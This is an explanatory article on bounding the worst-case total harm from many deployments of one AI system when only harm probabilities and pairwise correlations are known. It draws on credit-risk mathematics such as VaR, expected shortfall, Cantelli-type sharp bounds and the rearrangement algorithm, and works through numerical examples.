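# Worst-case bounds on total harm from many AI deployments when only pairwise correlations are known

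## What does it mean to bound the total harm from many deployments?

A worst-case bound on total harm is an upper limit on the damage that many deployments of one AI system could do in the same period, calculated without fully knowing how their failures are related. A deployment is one separate use of the system, such as one customer's installation. An assessor may have estimates only of how often a single deployment causes harm and perhaps of how strongly two deployments tend to fail together. Probability theory can turn these estimates into a limit on the total. Most of the mathematics comes from finance, where banks and insurers face the same problem with loans and policies.

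*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for an AI insurance market, defines the insurance term "accumulation risk" as the possibility that a single cause produces correlated losses across many policyholders at once. According to the blueprint, this risk is low or manageable today, but it is the most uncertain part of the premium and will grow as firms come to depend on a few model providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which one fault in an upstream model simultaneously reaches every customer that deployed the model.

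### From single deployments to a total

Suppose we observe n deployments for one year. A deployment's harm indicator is 1 if the deployment causes a harm event during the year and 0 if it does not. The harm probability, q, is the chance that the indicator is 1. The total harm, S, is the sum of the indicators, so if three deployments have indicators 1, 0 and 1, then S is 2. Frey and McNeil (2001), in *Modelling Dependent Defaults*, set up loan portfolios the same way, with a borrower's default in place of the harm event.

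The running example has 1,000 equal deployments, each with a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, and a correlation of 0.05 between any two. On average, 10 deployments cause harm in a year, regardless of how the failures depend on each other, because averages add.

But q alone does not determine how widely the total varies around that average. If two fair coins are tossed separately, both land heads a quarter of the time. If they are glued together with the same side up, both land heads half the time. If they are glued with opposite sides up, they never both land heads, because every toss gives exactly one head. In all three cases, each coin is fair and the average number of heads is one.

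The usual measure of how two deployments hang together is the pairwise correlation, ρ. It is 0 when they fail in the same year exactly as often as two independent deployments would, and 1 when they always fail together. For yes-or-no indicators with the same q, it depends only on the chance that both fail:

ρ = (P(both fail) − q²) / (q − q²), or, turned round, P(both fail) = q² + ρq(1 − q).

In the running example this gives 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.0099 = 0.000595. Two particular deployments both fail in about one year in 1,700, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent. If one deployment fails, even a correlation of 0.05 raises the chance that a given other one fails in the same year from 1% to nearly 6%.

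Correlation still describes only pairs, so it does not determine how the whole group behaves. A Risk.net article, *The limitations of using correlation in default prediction*, gives the example of 11 bonds, each with a 10% chance of default and no correlation between them. If the defaults were independent, all 11 bonds would default together about once in a hundred billion periods. But suppose that in 99% of periods exactly one bond, picked at random, defaults, and in the remaining 1% all of them do. Each bond then defaults with probability 9% + 1% = 10%. Any two default together with probability 1%, which is 10% squared, so their correlation is zero even though all 11 default together in one period out of a hundred.

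### The dependence structure, and why nobody can estimate all of it

The coin and bond examples are missing the dependence structure, which is the full rule for how all the parts fail together. Its standard mathematical form is the copula. For example, suppose each of 1,000 deployments draws a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and fails if the number is below 0.01. Each deployment then has a 1% probability of harm, and the copula is the joint distribution of the 1,000 numbers. Failures are independent if each deployment draws separately, but if all the deployments share a single draw, either all of them fail or none do.

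This picture rests on a theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) states that any joint distribution splits into the distributions of the single parts and a copula that couples them, and that the copula is unique when the single distributions are continuous. Yes-or-no indicators are not continuous, so many copulas can describe the same failures. The joint distribution of failures depends only on how often each group of numbers falls below 0.01 together.

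Even that much is out of reach for 1,000 deployments. Three deployments have 2³ = 8 possible patterns of failure. A thousand have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits, and the dependence structure assigns a probability to every pattern. An assessor who treats all deployments as interchangeable needs only the probabilities of the 1,001 possible totals, but each year of observation still supplies just one total, and the part of the distribution that matters most has the fewest observations. De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) note in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* that assessing a loan portfolio would require data on multiple simultaneous defaults, which are infrequent. Bernard and Vanduffel (2015) observe in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions* that analysts can often fit the distribution of a single risk fairly accurately, but that a joint model is hard to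 fit even with many observations. This situation, in which the individual distributions are known but their dependence is wholly or partly unknown, is called dependence uncertainty.

A mean and an average correlation look much easier to estimate. The mean requires only a count of failures, and the average correlation pools all 499,500 pairs into one number. Franke and Stolz (2009), in *A Duality Approach to the Worst Case Value at Risk*, argued that a robust estimate of a covariance (the correlation before scaling) often requires rather little data, in stark contrast to a copula. They were considering the losses of business divisions, which produce a figure every period. Data on rare harms are mostly zeros, so the argument applies less well to them.

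### Three ways to measure a bad year

Suppose a system causes no harm events in 95% of years, 20 in 4% of years and 300 in the remaining 1%. The tail probability at a level m is the chance that the yearly total S is at least m. In this example, it is 5% for m = 20 and 1% for m = 300.

Value at Risk (VaR) instead fixes the probability and gives the level. The 99% VaR is the smallest number that S stays at or below with a probability of at least 99%. In this example it is 20, and it would still be 20 if the 300 were 3,000.

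Expected shortfall (ES) accounts for the losses that VaR ignores by averaging over the worst share of years. The 99% ES is the average of S in the worst 1% of years, which is 300 here. At the 95% level, the VaR is 0, while the ES is (4 × 20 + 1 × 300) / 5 = 76. Much of the finance literature calls ES Tail Value at Risk. *Risk Aggregation and Diversification* (Bernard and Vanduffel, 2015) describes it as the average of all the VaRs from the chosen level upwards.

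### The two extremes of the running example

If the 1,000 deployments fail independently, S is very predictable. It follows the binomial distribution, the one for repeated coin tosses. At most 17 deployments fail in 98.6% of years and at most 18 in 99.3%, so the 99% VaR is 18. The 99% ES is barely higher, at about 19.3.

Now suppose we replace independence with no assumption about how failures are related. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) proved in *Model Risk in Credit Risk* that S can then have any distribution on the numbers 0 to n whose average is nq, which makes the worst case easy to find. To construct failures with a given distribution, we can draw a total from it and pick that many deployments at random to fail. Each deployment then fails with a probability equal to the average total divided by n, which is q.

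The worst case is therefore the distribution of S that has an average of 10 and the highest possible 99% VaR. Failures in ordinary years add to the average without raising the VaR, so let S be 0 in most years and some large number j in the others. If j occurs with probability p, the average is p × j, which must equal 10, so p = 10/j. No other distribution gives a higher VaR, because any S that reaches j with probability p has an average of at least p × j (Markov's inequality). For the 99% VaR to be as high as j, the chance of reaching j must exceed 1%, so 10/j > 0.01, or j < 1,000. The largest whole number that qualifies is 999, with a probability of about 1.001%.

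In this worst case, all but one of the 1,000 deployments cause harm in roughly one year in a hundred, and none do in other years. The one exception is due to how VaR is defined, so for practical purposes the worst case is that all 1,000 cause harm. If all 1,000 fail together with probability exactly 1%, then S is 0 in exactly 99% of years and the 99% VaR drops to 0, although the 99% ES is 1,000.

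The general rule from Fontana and colleagues is that, when q is smaller than 1 − α, the worst VaR at level α is the largest whole number below nq/(1 − α). For 100 loans with a default probability of 0.3%, the worst 99% VaR is 29. In the running example, q equals 1 − α. Their proposition includes this equality in its next case, which would give 1,000, one more than the definition of VaR allows. Other levels give the following values for the running example.

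| Level | VaR if failures are independent | Worst-case VaR with no knowledge of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 99 |
| 95% | 15 | 199 |
| 99% | 18 | 999 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 1,000 |

The first column hardly moves. The second grows in proportion to the rarity of the event until it runs out of deployments.

### Where the question came from

Mathematicians first studied the sum of two random quantities, asking how large or small its probabilities can be when only the distribution of each quantity is known. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer called this "a problem of Kolmogorov" in the title of a 1987 paper, which *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (2026) lists among its references. Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances*, trace the explicit answers to Makarov and Rüschendorf in the early 1980s.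 Later authors extended these bounds to longer sums, but there may be no dependence structure that reaches the extended bounds, in which case they are not sharp. Researchers therefore turned to numerical methods such as the rearrangement algorithm, which approximates the worst dependence structure by reordering the entries within each column of a table of possible losses. More recently, Côté and Wang (2026), in *The upper copula capacity*, study the largest probability that any copula can give to an event, and connect it to distant problems such as covering a shape with planks.

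The practical motive came from banks, which from the mid-1990s used credit portfolio models to decide how much capital to hold against loan defaults. Similar models underlay parts of Basel II, an international accord on bank capital. Babbs and Johnson (1999), in *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, noted that banks commonly set capital at the 99.90% or 99.95% level, where direct evidence about losses is practically unavailable. They asked how far a default probability and a pairwise correlation alone determine the number of defaults in a pool of loans, using a pool of 1,000 as one illustration. The concern persisted after Basel II, and Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, quoted an earlier complaint that the statistical models in use underestimated "the joint downside risk of different assets".

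### How to read a worst-case bound

A worst-case bound on tail probability or VaR is a value that no dependence structure consistent with the inputs can exceed. The bound is sharp if one of those structures attains it, and then only further information can lower it. The bound of 999 is sharp because the two-point distribution on 0 and 999 attains it.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of its inputs. If the harm probability q is 1%, the chance that at least 500 of the 1,000 deployments fail is at most 10/500, or 2%. If q is actually 2%, the bound is 4%, so an assessor who assumed 1% had no guarantee that the chance was at most 2%.

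The bound is not a forecast, since nobody expects deployments to fail 999 at a time or not at all. Babbs and Johnson called their worst cases "highly pathological" because the total can take only three values in them, though they pointed out that distributions with many more possible outcomes come arbitrarily close to them. De Vecchi and colleagues respond to the objection that such extreme dependence is unrealistic. They argue that analysts without sufficient data on extreme events should leave a broad range of behaviour open, and that extreme joint movements do occur in practice. That is a good reason not to dismiss the worst case, but a range from 18 to 999 is still of little use to an insurer setting a reserve.

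Lux and Papapantoleon also object that bounds using no dependence information are too wide for most practical purposes, and that the total ignorance they assume is often unrealistic because quantities such as correlations can be estimated. In the running example, the two-point distribution that produces the 999 gives any two deployments a correlation of about 0.999. An assessor who trusts the correlation figure of 0.05 can rule out that distribution and look for the worst one that remains.

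## How bad can the total be when the pairwise correlation is known?

A known correlation limits the total because it fixes the average number of failing pairs, and a year with many failures has many such pairs. The running example has 499,500 pairs of deployments, and each pair fails together with probability 0.000595, so the average year has about 297 failing pairs. A year in which 200 deployments fail has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 failing pairs. Such years can therefore happen at most 297/19,900, or about 1.5%, of the time, since any more would by themselves push the average above 297. Without the correlation, the best limit on the chance of 200 failures was 10/200, or 5%.

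Ramachandra and Natarajan (2022), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, credit a bound of this kind to Schmidt, Siegel and Srinivasan, and show it is the best possible in some cases but not in general. For 50 failures, counting pairs gives a limit of 24%, which is weaker than the 20% that follows from the harm probability alone. The sharp bound takes a little more work, but it also gives the distribution of failures that attains it.

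### From deployments to a mean and a variance

The total depends only on how many deployments fail. So we can take any dependence structure with the right harm probability and correlation, and randomly reassign each year's failures among the deployments without changing any yearly total. Each deployment still fails with probability q and each pair still has correlation ρ, because the shuffle averages over deployments that all had the same q and pairs that all had the same ρ. After the shuffle, all patterns with the same number of failures are equally likely.

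Lopsided structures cannot produce a worse year than even ones, because shuffling turns each lopsided structure into an even one with the same totals. Babbs and Johnson construct a lopsided structure with four loans, in which only one particular trio can ever default together.

The argument also runs backwards. As before, we can draw a total j from a chosen distribution and pick j deployments at random to fail, but the correlation now adds a condition on pairs. A given pair is among the j with probability j(j − 1)/(n(n − 1)), and averaged over all years this must equal the probability that both fail. Together with the harm probability, this condition fixes the mean M and the variance V of the total:

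M = nq

V = nq(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The total can have any distribution on the whole numbers from 0 to n with this mean and variance, and no other. In the running example, M is 10 and V is 9.9 × 50.95, or about 504.4, so the standard deviation is 22.5. If failures were independent, the variance would be 9.9 and the standard deviation 3.1. Even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by about 51, because each deployment is correlated with 999 others.

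The common correlation cannot be far below zero, because a variance cannot be negative. Fontana and colleagues give its lowest possible value as −1/(n − 1) when nq is a whole number. Here, that is about −0.001.

### Why three totals are enough

Let pⱼ be the probability that exactly j deployments fail. We want to make the tail probability

pₘ + pₘ₊₁ + … + pₙ

as large as possible, where no pⱼ is negative and

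Σ pⱼ = 1,  Σ j pⱼ = M,  Σ j² pⱼ = V + M².

The target and the conditions are all weighted sums of the unknowns, so this is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. In *Polynomially computable sharp probability bounds*, Boros traces such problems to George Boole in 1854 and their formulation as linear programs to Hailperin in 1965. Hailperin's version has one unknown for every pattern of failures, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰ here. Prékopa later combined the unknowns for all patterns with the same number of failures, which leaves 1,001.

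Boros warns that the smaller program can give a looser bound, because it uses only the sum of the pair probabilities instead of each one. For equal deployments the bound is just as tight, because we can always spread the probability of a total evenly over the patterns that produce it. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove this for uncorrelated events, and the same steps work for any common correlation.

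Some worst-case distribution has at most three different totals. If a distribution has more than three, we pick any four of them. Keeping the sum of the probabilities, the mean and the variance fixed gives three equations in four unknowns, so we can still shift probability among the four totals. We shift in a direction that does not lower the chance of reaching m, and stop when one of the four probabilities hits zero. We repeat this until at most three totals remain.

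Fontana and colleagues prove the general result and show that the largest VaR also occurs at one of these three-point distributions. For 100 loans with a default probability of 26.6% and a correlation of 1/6, they find the worst VaR by searching through all 32,372 such distributions. Babbs and Johnson's formulas make this search unnecessary.

### A parabola above a step

To find which three totals matter, we compare a step function with parabolas that lie on or above it. The step has height 0 for totals below m and height 1 from m upwards, so its average over all years is the tail probability. If a parabola h(s) = a + bs + cs² lies on or above the step at every whole number from 0 to n, its average is at least as large as the tail probability. That average depends only on M and V, so we can calculate it without knowing the dependence structure. Every such parabola therefore gives a valid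 upper bound on the tail probability.

Finding the parabola with the lowest average is the dual of the linear program. Bertsimas and Popescu (1999) describe the method for much more general problems in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*. They credit Isii and Karlin, who worked independently around 1960, with the result that the lowest average normally equals the highest tail probability. When the two are equal, the worst case can put probability only on totals where the parabola touches the step, because the parabola is higher than the step everywhere else and any probability there would make its average exceed the tail probability.

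For a large m, a good parabola stays near zero over the ordinary totals and climbs to 1 at m. Since only whole numbers count, it may dip below zero between two neighbours, k and k + 1:

h(s) = (s − k)(s − k − 1) / [(m − k)(m − k − 1)]

This curve touches the step at k, k + 1 and m. When k = 0, this is the pair-counting argument. When k is higher, we ignore the first k failures of the year and count pairs only among the rest, which works better when most years have several failures.

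For a smaller m the best parabola bends the other way. It starts at 0, reaches 1 at m, arches over the step and comes back down to 1 at n:

h(s) = s(m + n − s) / (mn)

It touches the step at 0, m and n.

### The sharp bound

The averages of these two parabolas give Babbs and Johnson's formulas. The last row of the table uses G = M − V/(m − M), and k is G rounded down to a whole number.

| Level m | Largest possible chance that S ≥ m | Totals in the worst case |
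|---|---|---|
| Up to (n − 1)q(1 − ρ) | 1 | All at or above m |
| From there to 1 + (n − 1)[q + ρ(1 − q)] | q[1 + (n − 1)(1 − q)(1 − ρ)/m] | 0, m and n |
| Beyond that | [(M − k)(M − k − 1) + V] / [(m − k)(m − k − 1)] | k, k + 1 and m |

In the running example, the first row applies up to m = 9 and the third from m = 61. The bound for nine failures is 1 because the total can be at least 9 every year, with 9 or 10 failures in nearly all years and 1,000 in about one year in 1,900.

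The result predates its use in finance. *Closed Form Two-Sided Bounds for Probabilities* (Boros and Prékopa, 1989) gives formulas that bound the chance that at least a given number of events occur. Its upper bound uses the expected number of events that occur and the expected number of pairs that occur together. Rewritten in terms of M and V, this bound is the same as Babbs and Johnson's.

It also contains two textbook inequalities. Markov's inequality replaces the parabola with the straight line s/m, whose average is M/m. The line touches the step only at 0 and m, so Markov's inequality is sharp only if the distribution on those two totals with mean M also has variance V. This occurs at m = M + V/M, about 60.4 in the example, which is the boundary between the second and third rows of the table.

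Cantelli's inequality, also known as the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, holds for any quantity with mean M and variance V:

P(S ≥ m) ≤ V / [V + (m − M)²], for m above M.

The parabola for Cantelli's inequality touches zero only at G, so the worst case has just two possible totals, G and m. If G is not a whole number, the number of failures cannot equal it, and the worst case instead uses the whole numbers on either side of G. This lowers the bound only slightly, from 5.862% to 5.860% for 100 failures. If G is negative, Cantelli's worst case is impossible because the number of failures cannot be negative, and the bound can be far too high. For 50 failures, Cantelli's inequality gives 24.0%, while the sharp bound is 19.8%.

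### The running example

The next table shows what the correlation adds to the harm probability.

| Harm events in a year | Worst chance, only q known | Worst chance, ρ = 0.05 | Worst chance, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 20% | 19.8% | 0.60% |
| At least 100 | 10% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| At least 200 | 5% | 1.4% | 0.027% |
| At least 500 | 2% | 0.21% | 0.0041% |
| All 1,000 | 1% | 0.051% | 0.0010% |

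A correlation of 0.05 barely limits the chance of at least 50 failures. If 50 deployments fail in a fifth of all years and none fail in the others, the correlation is already 0.039. Adding rare years in which all 1,000 fail raises it to 0.05. In the resulting worst case, no deployments fail in 80.2% of years, 50 fail in 19.8%, and all 1,000 fail in about one year in 9,100.

The correlation is much more informative about extreme totals. Knowing it lowers the worst-case probability that all the deployments fail by a factor of nearly 20. Most of this reduction follows from the fact that all 1,000 cannot fail more often than any given pair does, and a given pair fails together in only 0.0595% of years.

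The worst 99% VaR is the largest m whose bound exceeds 1%. The bound is 1.004% at 233 and 0.995% at 234, so the worst VaR is 233. In this worst case, 7 deployments cause harm in 25.8% of years, 8 in 73.2% and 233 in the remaining 1.004%. For 100 loans with a default probability of 1.7% and a correlation of 1/6, the same method gives a worst 99% VaR of 55, which matches the value Fontana and colleagues found by searching.

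| Level | VaR if failures are independent | Worst VaR, ρ = 0 | Worst VaR, ρ = 0.05 | Worst VaR, only q known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14 | 19 | 77 | 99 |
| 95% | 15 | 23 | 107 | 199 |
| 99% | 18 | 40 | 233 | 999 |
| 99.9% | 21 | 108 | 719 | 1,000 |

At the 99% level, knowing the correlation lowers the worst VaR by more than three quarters, to 233, which is still 13 times the VaR for independent failures. At the 90% level, it lowers the worst VaR only slightly.

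The worst expected shortfall (ES) is not much larger than the worst VaR. Let a be the average total in the worst 1% of years. To keep the overall mean at M, the other 99% of years must average (a − M)/99 less than M. The gap between the two groups alone contributes (a − M)²/99 to the variance. That contribution cannot exceed V, so a is at most M + √(99V), which is about 233.5. When only q was known, the worst 99% ES was 1,000. Years in which everything fails remain possible, but only if they are so rare that the worst 1% of years still averages no more than 233.5.

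Babbs and Johnson also derive the smallest possible tail probabilities. In the running example, the smallest possible chance of 62 or more failures is zero, because a total that is always 0, 60 or 61 can have the required mean and variance. An assessor who knows only q and ρ can therefore conclude only that the chance of at least 62 failures is between 0 and 15.7%.

### A higher correlation is not always worse

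In the running example, where ρ is 0.05, the worst 99% VaR is 233. It would be 113 if ρ were 0.01 and 453 if ρ were 0.2. The gap between the worst VaR and the mean grows roughly with the square root of ρ, so an assessor who underestimates the correlation by a factor of four underestimates the gap by a factor of about two.

Rounding the correlation up can understate the risk, because the bound in the second row of the formula table falls as ρ rises. If ρ were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the worst-case chance of at least 500 failures would rise from 0.21% to 0.82%, while the worst-case chance of at least 50 would fall from 19.8% to 16.8%. A higher correlation raises the variance, which forces some probability onto very large totals. Because the average is fixed at 10 failures a year, those very large totals limit how often years with 50 failures can occur.

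VaR can behave the same way. For 100 loans with a default probability of 0.3%, Fontana and colleagues find a worst 99% VaR of 22 at a correlation of 1/6, 21 at 1/2 and only 7 at 5/6. An assessor who overstates the correlation to be safe could report a limit that is too low for the true correlation. It is safer to compute the bound for every plausible correlation and take the highest.

### When the correlation is zero

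Suppose the correlation is zero, so that any two deployments fail independently. The sharp upper bound on the chance of at least 50 failures among the 1,000 deployments is then 0.60%, or one year in 166. If all 1,000 were jointly independent, which pairwise independence does not guarantee, the chance would be about 10⁻¹⁹. The worst 99% VaR is 40, compared with 18 under full independence.

In the worst case for 50 failures, there are 9 failures in 24.1% of years, 10 in 75.3% and 50 in 0.6%. The number of failures varies less across the ordinary years than it would if failures were independent, so those years contain slightly fewer failing pairs. The rare bad years make up the difference. Independent failures would produce an average of 49.95 failing pairs a year. In this worst case, the ordinary years contribute about 42.55 to that average and the bad years about 7.4, so no pair of deployments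 shows any correlation.

The 11 uncorrelated bonds in the earlier example all default together in 1% of periods, which is the highest rate possible. For 11 uncorrelated events with a probability of 10% each, Ramachandra and Natarajan's sharp bound on the chance that all of them occur is exactly 1%.

Another construction needs only ten fair coins. There are 1,023 different groups that contain at least one of the coins, and for each group we record whether its number of heads is even after all ten are tossed. Each record is "even" half of the time, and any two records are independent. Yet all 1,023 records are "even" whenever all ten coins land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the records were fully independent, the probability that all of them are "even" would be 1 in 2¹⁰²³. Ten hidden causes determine more than a thousand outcomes, and nobody could detect those causes by testing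 the outcomes two at a time.

### Slow decay, and no relief from numbers

When m is well above the mean, the sharp bound is close to Cantelli's, which falls only as the inverse square of the distance from the mean. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the worst-case probability only to about a quarter. Bertsimas and Popescu point out that a sum of uncorrelated quantities can be t standard deviations or more above its mean with a probability as high as 1/(1 + t²). At ten standard deviations this is about 1%, while a normal distribution gives about 10⁻²³. The central limit theorem, the usual reason to expect a normal distribution, does not hold for quantities that are merely uncorrelated.

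Insurers normally deal with uncertain totals by taking on more policies, so that the share that fails becomes predictable. To see whether this works here, let x be a share of the deployments instead of a number. The variance of the failing share is V/n², and as n grows it approaches

σ² = ρq(1 − q).

For shares above q + ρ(1 − q), which is 5.95% in the running example, the worst chance that at least a share x of the deployments fails approaches

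σ² / [σ² + (x − q)²].

For x = 1, when all deployments fail, this simplifies to ρq/(1 − q + ρq). With q = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, the limits are 1.35% for a fifth of the deployments, 0.21% for half of them and 0.050% for all of them. These are almost the same as the values for 1,000 deployments. Babbs and Johnson found a similar limit for loans with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 7.66%. The highest possible chance that every loan defaults approaches 0.4% as the number of loans grows.

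Whether adding deployments helps depends on whether σ² is zero. Bertsimas and Popescu show that knowing the mean and covariances of correlated quantities guarantees the law of large numbers only if the variance of their average shrinks to zero. The variance shrinks to zero when ρ = 0, but not when ρ is positive and stays fixed as deployments are added. The worst 99% VaR, as a share of all deployments, shows the difference.

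| Number of deployments | Worst 99% VaR, ρ = 0 | Worst 99% VaR, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 23.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 23.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 23.1% |

With zero correlation, the worst case falls toward the average of 1% as the number of deployments grows, although much more slowly than under full independence. With a correlation of 0.05, it stays at about 23% of all deployments, so the worst-case share is almost as large for a provider with a million customers as for one with a thousand.

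The worst case also no longer looks contrived in large groups. In small groups, it requires the total to take only a few exact values. With a million deployments, it can arise if the failure rate is about 0.78% in 99 years out of 100 and about 23% in the remaining year, and deployments fail independently of each other at that year's rate. A faulty update that raised the rate to 23% once in a hundred years could cause this. The average harm probability would still be 1%, and the correlation would still be 0.05.

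## What changes when deployments differ in size, risk or correlation?

A hospital network and a corner shop may run the same system, but a harm event at the hospital can be far more severe, and such events may happen there more often. The sharp bound for equal deployments relied on shuffling failures among them without changing the total harm, which doesn't work when deployments differ. Cantelli's inequality still applies because it requires only the mean and variance of the total.

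### Unequal losses

Let wᵢ be the loss if deployment i causes a harm event, and qᵢ its harm probability. The mean total loss, μ, is the sum of all the products wᵢqᵢ. The variance also requires the covariance of each pair, which is their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations. If the matrix Σ holds all the covariances and w lists the losses, the variance is

s² = w′Σw.

This is shorthand for multiplying each covariance by the losses of its two deployments and adding up the n² products. A deployment's covariance with itself is its variance.

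Setting Cantelli's limit on the tail probability equal to 1 − α and solving for the level gives

VaR at level α ≤ μ + s√(α/(1 − α)).

Under this bound, the total at the 99% level can be at most 9.95 standard deviations above its mean. For the running example, the bound is 233.5, almost the same as the sharp value of 233.

Moderate differences in size barely change the bound. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 deployments would lose 5.5 each if harmed and the other 900 would lose 0.5 each, which keeps the total at stake at 1,000. With a harm probability of 1% and a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, the bound rises only to 238. If one deployment instead accounts for half of the total and the rest share the other half equally, the bound rises to 541, because most of the variance now comes from that one deployment. In the first case, nearly all of it comes from the many pairs.

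### Adding the individual loss distributions

An assessor may also know how each deployment's loss is distributed, which supplies a second limit. VaR never exceeds expected shortfall (ES) at the same level, and the ES of a total never exceeds the sum of the individual ES values, since at worst all the deployments have their worst years together. If B is that sum, the result of Rüschendorf, Vanduffel and Bernard (2017) is that

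VaR at level α ≤ the smaller of μ + s√(α/(1 − α)) and B.

Each of the 100 loans in the earlier example defaults in 0.3% of years, so its average over its worst 1% of years is 0.3, and B is 30. This is just above the worst VaR of 29 that Fontana and colleagues found without any knowledge of dependence. In the running example, each ES is 1 and B is 1,000, so the covariance limit of 233.5 is much lower. Bernard (2024), in *Robust Risk Management*, gives the variance below which the covariance limit is smaller than B. For the running example, this threshold is 9,900, the variance if all 1,000 deployments always fail together.

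The total reaches the limit only if it equals one value, b, in every bad year and a lower value, a, in every other year. VaR depends on the mildest bad year, so any worse year uses up mean and variance without raising VaR.

Individual losses must therefore offset each other within the bad years. Take two losses, each spread evenly between 0 and 100. If they always move together, the 90% VaR of their sum is 180. If instead both have their worst tenth in the same years, but the highest values of one are paired with the lowest values of the other within those years, the sum is 190 in each of them. Losses that always move together give the highest ES, but not necessarily the highest VaR.

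### Searching for the worst dependence

When losses have different distributions, a dependence structure that reaches the limit is usually hard to write down, so researchers search for one with the rearrangement algorithm. The algorithm uses a table with a row for each equally likely case and a column for each loss. Reordering the entries within a column changes the dependence between losses but not their individual distributions. The algorithm sorts one column at a time in the opposite order to the sum of the other columns, so that the column's largest entry is paired with the smallest sum. Bernard gives an example with the four worst cases of three losses, whose totals are initially 11, 15, 25 and 29. After rearrangement every total is 20, so the smallest total has risen from 11 to 20.

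The extended rearrangement algorithm of Rüschendorf and colleagues adds a limit on the variance. Its table includes ordinary cases as well as bad ones, plus an extra column with −b for the bad cases and −a for the others. The algorithm tries to bring every row sum, including the extra column, as close to zero as possible.

A small example has three losses and four equally likely years. The first loss takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second 0, 5, 6 and 10, and the third 0, 3, 6 and 12. The mean total is 13. Suppose the variance is at most 3 and one year in four counts as bad, so α is 75%. The formula gives b = 13 + √3 × √3 = 16 for the bad year, and the other three years must total 12 each to keep the mean at 13. The search starts with each loss sorted in increasing order, so the largest values all fall in the same year.

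| Year | Target | Start | Reorder first loss | Reorder second loss | Reorder first loss again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 10 + 0 = 14 | 2 + 10 + 0 = 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 | 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 | 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 | 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 | 2 + 5 + 6 = 13 | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 + 10 + 12 = 26 | 1 + 10 + 12 = 23 | 1 + 0 + 12 = 13 | 4 + 0 + 12 = 16 |

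In the first step, the second and third losses minus the target come to −12, −4, 0 and 6, so the first loss takes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order. The third loss is already in the right order when its turn comes. We keep the targets in place throughout, because only the order of the losses relative to them matters. The final totals have a variance of exactly 3 and reach the limit of 16. Without the limit on variance, the worst year could total 26, as it does at the start. (Since the total is 12 in exactly 75% of years, 16 is strictly the VaR at levels just above 75%.)

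Trying every arrangement is feasible only for tiny tables. With N rows and d columns there are (N!)^(d−1) arrangements, according to *Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015). That is 576 for the table above and about 10⁵⁹ for ten rows and ten columns. The algorithm is much faster, but it can stop at an arrangement that can't be improved by reordering any single column, even though a better arrangement exists. Bernard describes a variant that moves blocks of columns together and often leaves 10 to 100 times less variance in the row sums. Bernard, Chen and colleagues report a further version that improves results twice as much as other block methods do for large portfolios of unequal risks.

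Any arrangement the algorithm finds is a possible dependence structure, so if it respects the variance limit, its VaR is a lower bound on the worst case. The formula gives an upper bound. Rüschendorf's *Risk bounds and partial dependence information* compares the two for 100 losses with a fairly heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding a large amount falls as the inverse cube of that amount. At a correlation of 0.15, the algorithm finds a 99% VaR of 366.0 and the formula gives 367.3. Without the variance limit, the upper bound would be 577.6.

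The covariance bound also helps when portfolios are very uneven. Bernard applied it to 4,495 corporate loans from a European bank, with a total exposure of 18,643 million euros and default probabilities between 0.01% and 15%. The largest tenth of the loans made up 70% of the exposure. With a default correlation of 0.10, using the variance lowered the upper limit on the 99% VaR from 6,973 million euros to 1,245 million.

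Bernard, Denuit and Vanduffel (2014), in *Measuring Portfolio Risk under Partial Dependence Information*, argue that little is lost by using only the mean of the total loss in place of all the individual distributions, provided the total's variance or higher moments are available. An assessor with a good estimate of that variance may therefore gain little from modelling each customer's losses in detail. They also note that loss statistics sometimes exist only for the whole portfolio.

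### What a full correlation matrix adds

For equal deployments, w′Σw depends only on the average correlation, so rearranging the correlations within the matrix doesn't change the covariance bound. But the full matrix contains more information than this average, and one can use that information in other arguments.

Suppose the 1,000 deployments consist of 20 independent groups of 50 copies, and copies in the same group always fail together. The harm probability is still 1%. Of the 499,500 pairs, the 24,500 within a group have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0. The average correlation is 0.049, almost the same as in the running example.

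An assessor who knows only the average correlation can use the formulas for equal deployments, which limit the chance that all 1,000 fail to about 0.05%. With the full correlation matrix, the assessor can pick two deployments from different groups. Their correlation is zero, so both fail with probability q², or 0.01%, and the chance that all 1,000 fail can't be higher than that. The true chance is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

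No argument from the matrix alone can improve on 0.01%. Deployments with the same harm probability and a correlation of 1 always fail together, so the problem reduces to 20 uncorrelated events. Ramachandra and Natarajan prove a sharp bound for such events, which gives the third column of this table.

| Harm events in a year | Limit from the average correlation | Limit from the full matrix | True chance |
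|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 19.8% | 19.8% | 18.2% |
| At least 100 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| At least 500 | 0.21% | 0.042% | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All 1,000 | 0.050% | 0.010% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |

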